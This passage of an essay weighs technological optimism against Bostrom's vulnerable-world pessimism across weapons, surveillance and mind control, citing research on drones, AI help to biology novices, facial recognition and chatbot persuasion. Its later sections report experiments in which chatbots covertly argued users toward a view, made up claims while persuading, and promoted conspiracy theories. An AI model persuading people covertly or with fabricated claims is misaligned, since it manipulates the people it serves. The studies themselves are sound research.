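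But a black ball might not follow a trend. The largest bomb dropped before August 1945 weighed about ten tons, and the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Nobody could have predicted that jump from data on the bombs dropped through July 1945.

### Deutsch on nuclear weapons

Deutsch defends even nuclear weapons, as long as the right countries have them. In the dialogue Walker hosted, Deutsch argued that nuclear weapons are why governments have not developed a wide variety of other civilization-ending weapons. He argued that attacking America with germs would be pointless even if America had no germ weapons, because it would retaliate with nuclear ones. In his view, this deterrent gives Enlightenment countries "decades of leeway" to suppress hostile states.

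Pinker asked whether there could have been a history with microchips, vaccines and moonshots but no weapons of mass destruction. Deutsch doubted that many such histories are possible. He thought that even without the Manhattan Project, countries like North Korea would have the bomb by now, and that they would be much more dangerous if the West did not have it too.

History supports only part of this. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, while thousands of American nuclear weapons were aimed at it. Deterrence didn't prevent the programme, though it may have prevented the weapons from being used. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Deterrence also needs someone to retaliate against, so it offers little protection from a group like Aum Shinrikyo.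 Deutsch's claim about leeway covers only hostile states.

He also thinks that the leeway is temporary, since nuclear weapons cost a shrinking share of a country's wealth, and that humanity is doomed unless it eventually spreads the Enlightenment to bad actors. Bostrom argues that winning over most of them would not be nearly enough. Nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to devastate civilization with some future weapon. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people would move it less than a third of the way across one of these six ranges, so it would avert disaster in only about 5 per cent of cases.

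This argument applies to weapons that individuals can use. Where only a few states can build a weapon, Bostrom agrees that changing even a few minds could help greatly. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Deutsch's hope of changing minds is reasonable for governments, which have sometimes changed their outlook completely, as Germany and Japan did after 1945. For weapons that lone fanatics could obtain, almost everyone would have to be persuaded.

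### The offence-defence balance

Whether new weapons make people safer depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending against the attack. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in many cases, as both sides invest more, the balance shifts first towards the attacker and later towards the defender. For example, a small army cannot cover a long border, so as both armies grow from a low level, the attacker can exploit the gaps more effectively. Once the defenders have enough soldiers to cover the whole border, there are no gaps left to exploit.

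The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find each one. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker breaks in if it finds any that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker breaks in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
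| 99% | 9% |

More investment by both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then helps the defender. This assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, that the defender can repair them, and that the world can survive the break-ins in the meantime.

When both sides expand their nuclear forces, the attacker can gain. If 1,000 warheads meet a defence that stops 90 per cent of them, 100 get through. If both sides double their forces and the defence still stops 90 per cent, 200 get through. Biological weapons are harder to judge. Attackers might create new germs, so the number of weaknesses to defend against isn't fixed, and nobody can repair a human body as quickly as a computer program. But clean indoor air and good masks also work against new germs, so enough investment in them might eventually favour the defender.

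Even a purely defensive weapon can make war more likely. A country that could shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left after a surprise attack could strike first with less fear of retaliation. This risk was one reason for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

### Whether war has become less deadly

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that war has become less deadly since 1945, even as weapons improved. By his figures, the yearly rate of deaths in war fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. He attributes the decline mostly to trade, democracy and changing attitudes, and doubts that nuclear deterrence explains much of it. If he is right, the decline supports optimism but is poor evidence for Deutsch's argument about leeway.

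Pinker's statistical critics reply that a few enormous wars dominate the death totals. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in wars between states since the 1820s, so one more war on that scale would erase the trend. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2016 that such wars are so rare that seven decades without one proves little. In 2018 Aaron Clauset analysed wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was statistically distinguishable from chance. Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate once they started.

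Not every statistician agrees. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård reported in 2020 that wars between states had tended to be smaller since about 1965. Pinker never claimed another great war was impossible. The world has become more violent since he wrote. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any year since 1946. About 129,000 people died in battle that year, or 1.6 per 100,000. That rate is above the low point of the 2000s but far below the rate in the early 1950s.

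Both sides could be right, because most wars may have become less deadly in proportion to the world's population while the worst possible war has become much deadlier. Pinker's figures are therefore evidence against the pessimistic view that every advance in weapons leads to more killing, but not against Bostrom's argument.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

Small drones have become one of the main means of killing in the war in Ukraine. In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, who chaired the Ukrainian parliament's defence and intelligence committee, estimated that drones caused about 70 per cent of all Russian and Ukrainian casualties, and commanders reported up to 80 per cent in some battles. These estimates come from one side in the war. Drones have also partly replaced artillery, so their high share doesn't mean that total casualties are higher than they would have been without drones.

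A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank worth millions. This can make a country harder to conquer, because the tanks and soldiers most exposed to drones are usually those trying to advance. Drones helped Ukraine's smaller army hold its ground, and Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. But civilians near the front have benefited little. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in January 2025 than any other weapon.

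Most of these drones have had human pilots, which limits how many a small group can use at once. Weapons that find and attack targets without a pilot remove that limit. If one person could release 10,000 of them, drones would start to resemble Bostrom's Type 1. He also lists swarms of killer drones among the possible sources of a safe first strike.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether they will be. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the reluctant countries already have the technology. The talks took place under a convention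 whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did so in the 1990s, and more than 160 countries joined their treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could face the same difficulty.

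### A bet on a biological disaster

In 2017 Rees bet Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, in a single event starting by the end of 2020. His prediction included accidents as well as attacks. He expected thousands or even millions of people to be able to cause such a disaster by then, and he was as worried about "individual weirdos" as about organized terrorists.

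COVID-19 caused well over a million casualties, so the bet came to depend on the origin of the virus. Ridley reported in *The Spectator* in December 2024 that the two men had agreed on a rule in 2022. Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. None did, so Pinker won.

We can learn very little about the danger from the result. Ridley, an optimist who would once have taken Pinker's side, now thinks Rees was right and that the agencies were unwilling to give any view. Rees thought the odds had tilted towards a leak, and Pinker put the probability of one at 60 per cent, though he expected to win. In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) explains that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, whereas a scientist should keep revising beliefs as evidence arrives. The origin is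 still uncertain. In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization said the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but that it could not rule out a leak without information that China had not shared.

The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic, whatever its origin, led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. A germ would have to cause about 80 times as many to meet Bostrom's threshold for a black ball.

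AI has made Rees's claim about how many people could cause such a disaster more pressing. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) starts its biosecurity argument from recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses. Guerra calls for several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an effective AI-enabled weapon. But the scientists who produced the viruses were trained, and Bostrom's Type 1 depends on what untrained people can do.

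Studies of whether AI helps novices with biology have given mixed results. In a 2026 study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. The research group Active Site tested practical skills in a 2025 randomized trial, in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

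Together, these studies suggest that AI in 2025 helped novices much more with knowledge than with skilled manual work. This is some comfort, since building a weapon requires both. But models have improved greatly since the trial, so its result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the best models of late 2026.

### Which weapons an optimist can defend

Optimists have no good case for biological weapons. Contagious ones can spread back to the country that releases them, and a country with nuclear weapons doesn't need them for deterrence. Even Deutsch treats them as a threat for other weapons to deter. Optimists can still call the underlying biology good because it is dual-use knowledge that medicine needs, but that doesn't justify the weapons.

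The case for nuclear weapons depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that without them the great powers would fight a world war every 50 years, each killing 100 million people. If deterrence prevented all of these wars, it would save an average of 2 million lives a year. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. With 5 billion deaths, nuclear weapons would save lives on balance only if the risk of nuclear war were below 1 in 2,500 a year. A risk of 1 per cent a year would be 25 times that threshold.

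A democracy with a nuclear-armed enemy can make a better argument for keeping its weapons: giving them up would not eliminate the enemy's. That can justify possession even if the world would have been better off had nobody built the bomb. An optimist who calls the invention itself good has to accept Deutsch's claim that somebody worse would have built it anyway, and assume that people will use the decades of leeway to make deterrence unnecessary.

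The case for new weapons is strongest for defensive ones, particularly air defences and the anti-tank weapons that make invasion harder. They are good on balance if they protect territory better than they help to seize it, if they don't make a first strike safer, and if small groups cannot use them for mass killing. Ukraine's piloted drones arguably meet these conditions so far. As fully autonomous drones become cheaper, small groups could use them for mass killing, unless defences against them become cheap too.

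## Surveillance

Surveillance technology makes it cheaper to watch people. Police can use it to catch murderers, but governments can also use it to find and punish their critics. Rulers have spied on their subjects for thousands of years, but until recently none could afford to watch everyone closely.

### From informers to software

East Germany probably came closest to total surveillance. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff at the end, according to the Stasi Records Archive's handbook *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that it also had about 189,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Together, that is about one employee or informer for every 57 people.

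Even the Stasi had only enough staff to watch a small minority of East Germans around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person takes just over four people working 40 hours each. If all the staff had done nothing else, they could have watched about 22,000 people, or one in 740. For everyone else the Stasi relied on informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The informers looked for anything from privately expressed opinions to political activity, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection.

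Technology has removed most of this labour. In 2014 the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect by car cost American police about $275 an hour, because it took five officers. A GPS tracker left on the car for four weeks cost 36 cents an hour. Tracking the suspect's phone through its network for a month could cost as little as 4 cents an hour.

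Software can now do much of the listening and reading. Suppose a person speaks and writes 16,000 words a day, and a program can read a million words for 20 cents, a realistic price for a small language model. Reading a year of one person's words would cost about $1.20, and doing the same for 16 million people would cost less than $20 million. By comparison, employing 91,000 people at $40,000 a year would cost $3.6 billion. Collecting the words would cost more than reading them, but most people already pay for a phone that could record them.

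Once a facial recognition system exists, watching one more person costs almost nothing. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a single city's police department in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang bought such a system. It had to cover at least 30 million people, nearly twice the population of East Germany.

Acting on the results still takes people. If a program wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, a country of 16 million would have 16,000 false alarms a day. Police would have to investigate them all if they wanted to convict only the guilty, but not if they mainly wanted to frighten people.

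### Protest and repression

Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after a rise in unrest. A simple comparison of unrest in places with more and less of the technology would mislead, because police buy it where they expect trouble.

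The researchers got around this problem by using weather that makes unrest more likely, since officials can't control it. They found that such weather caused less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. An increase in facial recognition of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that automated analysis made them useful. AI bought by public bodies other than the police had no clear effect either.

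This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In the main analysis, the reduction of a quarter is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. The police's purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so something else about the places that bought more could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

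They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, as one would expect if software replaces watchers, and that companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. The second finding is a problem for Deutsch, who thinks that sustained progress needs a culture that tolerates critics. He could reply that the new products were mostly small improvements, and that repression produces these rather than breakthroughs, though small improvements may be all that a government needs to stay in power.

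Better information can also change how a government treats everyone else. In a 2021 study, the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. Xu argues that dictators who can't identify their enemies have to keep the whole population fairly content. Once they can tell who their enemies are, they can arrest those few people and spend less on the rest.

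Anita Gohdes found that in the Syrian civil war, the government's killings more often targeted particular individuals where people had more internet access, while its violence was more indiscriminate where access was limited. Targeted killing may spare bystanders, but it also destroys an opposition more efficiently.

### Trust and speech

Surveillance can do damage that outlasts the government responsible for it. Each Stasi district office decided how many informers to recruit, so the number often changed sharply at a district border. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares people from counties on either side of these borders, using a survey that followed East Germans for two decades after reunification.

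The researchers counted an average of 38 informers per 10,000 people. An extra 14 per 10,000, or one standard deviation, lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, cut monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The effects on trust appeared before the economic ones, which fits the researchers' view that distrust lowered incomes. In the journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) again found lower trust, lower incomes and more unemployment.

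These results may not carry over to cameras and software. Stasi informers were often friends or colleagues, so East Germans had good reason to distrust the people around them. People monitored by computer may distrust the state but still trust their neighbours. Automated surveillance might therefore do less harm to social life than the Stasi did, even while giving the government more information.

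Surveillance may make people more cautious about what they read and say. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies collected. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, later found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had fallen by at least a fifth, although reading them was legal. In a small experiment with 255 people, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring them. Among those reminded, people who considered such monitoring justified became less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular.

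Neither study shows how long the effect lasts, and interest in terrorism may have fallen for other reasons. But if the effect is real, Deutsch has particular reason to worry, because error correction depends on people being willing to express unpopular opinions.

### What surveillance does about crime

Surveillance also has measurable benefits. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 evaluations of security cameras and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras, relative to similar places without them. Crime fell most in car parks, by 37 per cent, but they found no significant effect on violent crime.

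DNA databases seem to work better. In 2005, Denmark expanded its database to include many more of the people charged with crimes. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø found that adding people to the database reduced their reoffending in the following year by up to 42 per cent, apparently because they knew the police were more likely to catch them. If so, the database protected potential victims without longer prison sentences.

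Facial recognition can help police find people they are already looking for. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to ten false alerts and 962 arrests, or about one arrest for every 3,100 faces.

A pessimist who ignored these benefits would make the mistake that Deutsch complains about. But the strongest results come from a narrow use in Denmark, which recorded the DNA of people it had charged and did not track the whole population. The London system, by contrast, scans everyone who passes and compares them with a watch list, so the police could use the same cameras to find protesters just by changing the list.

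### Encryption, filming the police and better laws

Technology also protects people from surveillance. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, and more than 3 billion people use it through WhatsApp alone. A government that wants to read the messages has to break into phones one at a time, which is expensive. Encryption therefore restores some of the practical protection people had when surveillance required thousands of staff.

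Encryption offers only partial protection, however. It usually hides what people write but not whom they contact or when, and it doesn't hide a face from a camera. Governments can also pressure the companies that provide it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after the government reportedly demanded access to them. AI systems have also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography itself.

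Citizens can use cheap cameras to watch the state in return. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". A teenager, Darnella Frazier, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck for about nine minutes, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Without her video, the public might well have accepted the police's account.

But the video mattered because newspapers could publish it and a court could act on it. Where the government controls both, a film of police brutality mostly endangers whoever made it. Cameras that the police control may also achieve less. When researchers randomly assigned body cameras among 2,224 police officers in Washington, DC, they found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. A government can also combine and search footage from thousands of streets, while a citizen with a phone records only one.

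A third reply is that bad laws are to blame, not the tools. Much of this is true. Denmark and China both have advanced police technology, but their citizens face very different risks from it. Laws can also adapt. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's past phone locations from a mobile network, which removed some of the temptation to collect this data just because prices were low.

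The weakness of this reply is that the high cost of surveillance used to protect people even when laws were bad. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case about GPS tracking that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The Stasi took decades to recruit its staff, whereas a new government could take over an automated system on its first day. If a democracy has a 1 per cent chance each year of electing leaders who would abuse such a system, the chance that it elects them at least once in 50 years is about 39 per cent. Good laws reduce the danger only as long as leaders obey them and opponents can enforce them.

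### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A government may be able to watch people on a very large scale without breaking the law. This was part of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

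Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon considered these restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered the matter. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the president and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company", according to WFMD, a local news outlet.

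The courts have disagreed about the designation. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the department had acted under two different statutes, which led to two separate cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government's measures were "unlawful retaliation". She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

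In the second case, before a federal appeals court in Washington, one judge called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a May hearing (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). But the court upheld it in September, with one judge dissenting, so by late that month Anthropic had won against only one of the two designations. The company was considering its options, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

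The Pentagon's assurance limits surveillance only as far as the law does. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had bought phone location data, including Americans' data, from commercial brokers and had searched it without warrants. An agency that believes such purchases are legal could use AI to combine the data into a detailed account of someone's life, and consider that a lawful purpose too. Still, the Pentagon had a reason to refuse the restrictions even if it planned no such surveillance, because a supplier that interprets its own conditions could interfere with military operations.

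Blanche has a point that a private company is an odd guardian of the public's rights. A company is also a weak guardian, because the Pentagon can buy a rival's model and, Axios reports, Anthropic itself argues that it cannot control its models once they are running in classified settings. A law from Congress defining which uses of AI count as lawful surveillance would bind every supplier and agency, and voters could hold the legislators who wrote it responsible.

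### Whether cheap surveillance favours those in power

Rulers have always depended on the cooperation of many people, who might refuse. The Stasi had about 280,000 staff and informers but could not save the government. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the authorities knew a great deal about the opposition but did not use force, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Information alone therefore doesn't keep a government in power. But if software does most of the watching, rulers need the loyalty of fewer people, so fewer have a chance to refuse.

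Communications technology can also help the opposition. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied how VK, a Russian social network, affected the protests that followed Russia's 2011 election. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in the number of VK users in a city raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

The same openness can later expose protesters to the police. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, apparently used facial recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro days later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, after Russia had left the court's jurisdiction.

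Cheap surveillance probably favours, on balance, whoever already governs. An opposition has to persuade many people to act together, often in public, while the government needs only to identify the organizers. This advantage is smaller in a democracy with independent courts, where the reduction in crime may justify the surveillance. People in a dictatorship suffer the disadvantages and have no means to correct them.

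### Bostrom's remedy

Pessimists disagree about surveillance because some of them think it may be the only protection against new weapons. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and a small group could one day destroy civilization, the police would have to stop nearly every attempt. If 8,000 people would use such a weapon given the chance, a system that stopped 99 per cent of them would still leave 80.

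In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes what sufficient surveillance might look like. Everyone wears an ironically named "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of the world's income. He doesn't recommend introducing the device now, but he claims that protection from devastation is a considerable reason in favour of such a system, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is to be true.

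He also lists reasons against such surveillance. It could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people bland and conventional. Other writers think these dangers are decisive, which is why *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects the remedy. If a state with this much power could also control what people think, its subjects might never be able to remove it.

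In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next 1,000 years and last for another 1,000 or more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, because people in a dictatorship could see that others lived better and might escape to join them. He put it at 25 per cent if only one country remained.

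If lasting tyranny is as bad as devastation, then on Caplan's numbers, which are guesses, uniting the world under one government would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of devastation by about 25 percentage points. Unification would be easy to justify if devastation were otherwise almost certain, as in Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, but a reduction that large would be impossible if the chance were only 10 per cent to begin with. Bostrom's remedy requires strong global governance but not necessarily a single state, so the comparison is inexact.

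A weapon that anyone could build might spread within weeks, so a surveillance system would have to exist beforehand, when nobody could be sure that it was necessary. Building it early would expose people to abuse until the weapon arrived, which might never happen.

Governments can address the dangers they already know about with narrower measures than near-total surveillance. Nuclear bombs need scarce materials, and many dangerous viruses would be hard to make without synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. Officials can monitor those materials without monitoring everyone who might misuse them. Near-total surveillance would be easier to defend if a weapon needed only everyday materials.

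## Control of minds

Surveillance helps a government find its critics, but it doesn't stop people from becoming critics. Technology might prevent that in three ways. Persuasion gives people arguments or claims, which they can examine and reject. Control over what people see is harder to resist, because people can't weigh arguments they never see. Direct intervention acts on the brain with drugs, electricity or implants, without giving people reasons.

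At present, persuasion can shift opinions noticeably once someone is paying attention. Changing what people see on one website usually has small effects, though a monopoly over information can do much more. Nobody can yet give people particular beliefs by direct intervention.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

The economist Maja Adena and colleagues measured the political effect of radio by comparing German districts with better and worse reception. From 1929 to 1932 the democratic government slanted radio news in its own favor, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took control of the broadcasts, and by the election five weeks later radio was helping his party. Later, antisemitic broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but led fewer people to do so in places with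 little such history.

In Rwanda in 1994, the station RTLM encouraged Hutus to kill Tutsis. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that received its signal with villages where hills happened to block it, and used later prosecutions to estimate how many people took part in the killing. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or a tenth of the violence, to the broadcasts. The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio mattered so much, because most of the killers he interviewed said other people had recruited them face to face. Both could be right, because Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the station caused more militia violence indirectly, by drawing in people from neighbouring villages, than among those who could hear it.

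### Why mass persuasion often fails

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. If our ancestors had usually lost by believing what others told them, they would have evolved to stop listening. People therefore check new claims against what they already believe and what they know of the speaker. On this view, which fits the German radio study well, propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they already think or gives them an excuse for what they already want to do.

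Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, advertising and direct mail in American elections. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero.

The evidence on children is less reassuring. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth analysed German surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that people who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme antisemitic views. Their schooling still affected their beliefs after half a century of democracy. The effect was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, as Mercier would expect. But a child who hears the same claims from teachers, youth leaders, films and radio has very little to check them against.

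Propaganda can also discourage dissent without making people more satisfied with their government. The political scientist Haifeng Huang found that Chinese students who had received more political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but were more likely to think the government was strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

### Changing the feed

Social media companies can change what millions of people see without telling them. In 2012, researchers at Facebook and Cornell hid some positive or negative posts from 689,003 users. After a week with fewer positive posts, people's own posts contained about one fewer positive word per 1,000. In an earlier experiment, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who had already voted. Researchers estimated that this produced 340,000 extra votes, or about one for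 every 180 people who saw the reminder, which is enough to decide a close election.

Political opinions have proved harder to move. Around the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. After three months they found no measurable effect on polarization or on belief in false claims. In 2024, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. This did change how warmly the users felt about the other party, by about 2 points out of 100.

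Some effects of a social media algorithm may last after people stop using it. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological feed or to the company's algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching to the chronological feed.

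Each of these experiments changed one source of information for a few weeks or months while people kept their other sources. They are therefore poor evidence about what a government could do if it controlled every source for a lifetime.

### What chatbots can change

AI chatbots are more persuasive than most earlier media, at least in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. A conversation of about nine minutes with a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Supplying many factual claims increased persuasion much more than tailoring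 the arguments to the individual, which added less than 1 point.

The more persuasive systems were generally less accurate. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, that version of GPT-4o became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling another model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive. People seem to respond to the number of claims, and models that produce more claims seem to make more of them up.

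Chatbots can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause. Someone who wants to mobilize people may therefore not need to change many minds. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to have the conversation.

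*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 Americans who used a chatbot for ordinary purposes. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

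| | Eight weeks of secret persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. Four in ten people in the secret persuasion group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The secret arguments were also brief, and people who received more of them were no more persuaded. People in this group noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and were less willing to recommend it.

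This is good evidence for Mercier's view as long as people can choose another chatbot. A company that pushes harder risks losing its customers, as Velez and colleagues point out. A government that permits only one chatbot wouldn't face that risk, and it could also train the model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it to be.

### Chatbots against conspiracy theories

The same technology can correct false beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who already suspected a conspiracy discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. On a 100-point scale, their belief fell about 7 points more than that of people who discussed something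 unrelated. This is striking because little was known about the first gunman, so the chatbot had few facts to offer and relied more on urging caution. Evidence that the effect lasted was mixed.

Chatbots can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they can weaken it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had almost the same effects. People who heard the case for the theory considered the arguments better and the chatbot more collaborative than those who heard the case against it.

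A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, lowering belief by 19.2 points to below its starting level. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds, while leaving it roughly as good at debunking them. These results support Deutsch's confidence in error correction, but they also show that such correction depends on someone supplying it.

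### Drugs, implants and stimulation

The best-known attempt to control minds directly failed. During the Korean War, American officials feared that communists had learned to brainwash prisoners, although only 21 of the roughly 4,400 American prisoners who survived chose to stay with their captors. In 1953 the CIA began MKUltra, a secret programme that tested LSD, hypnosis, electric shocks and other methods, often on people without their consent. Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell to his death from a hotel window nine days after the agency secretly gave him LSD.

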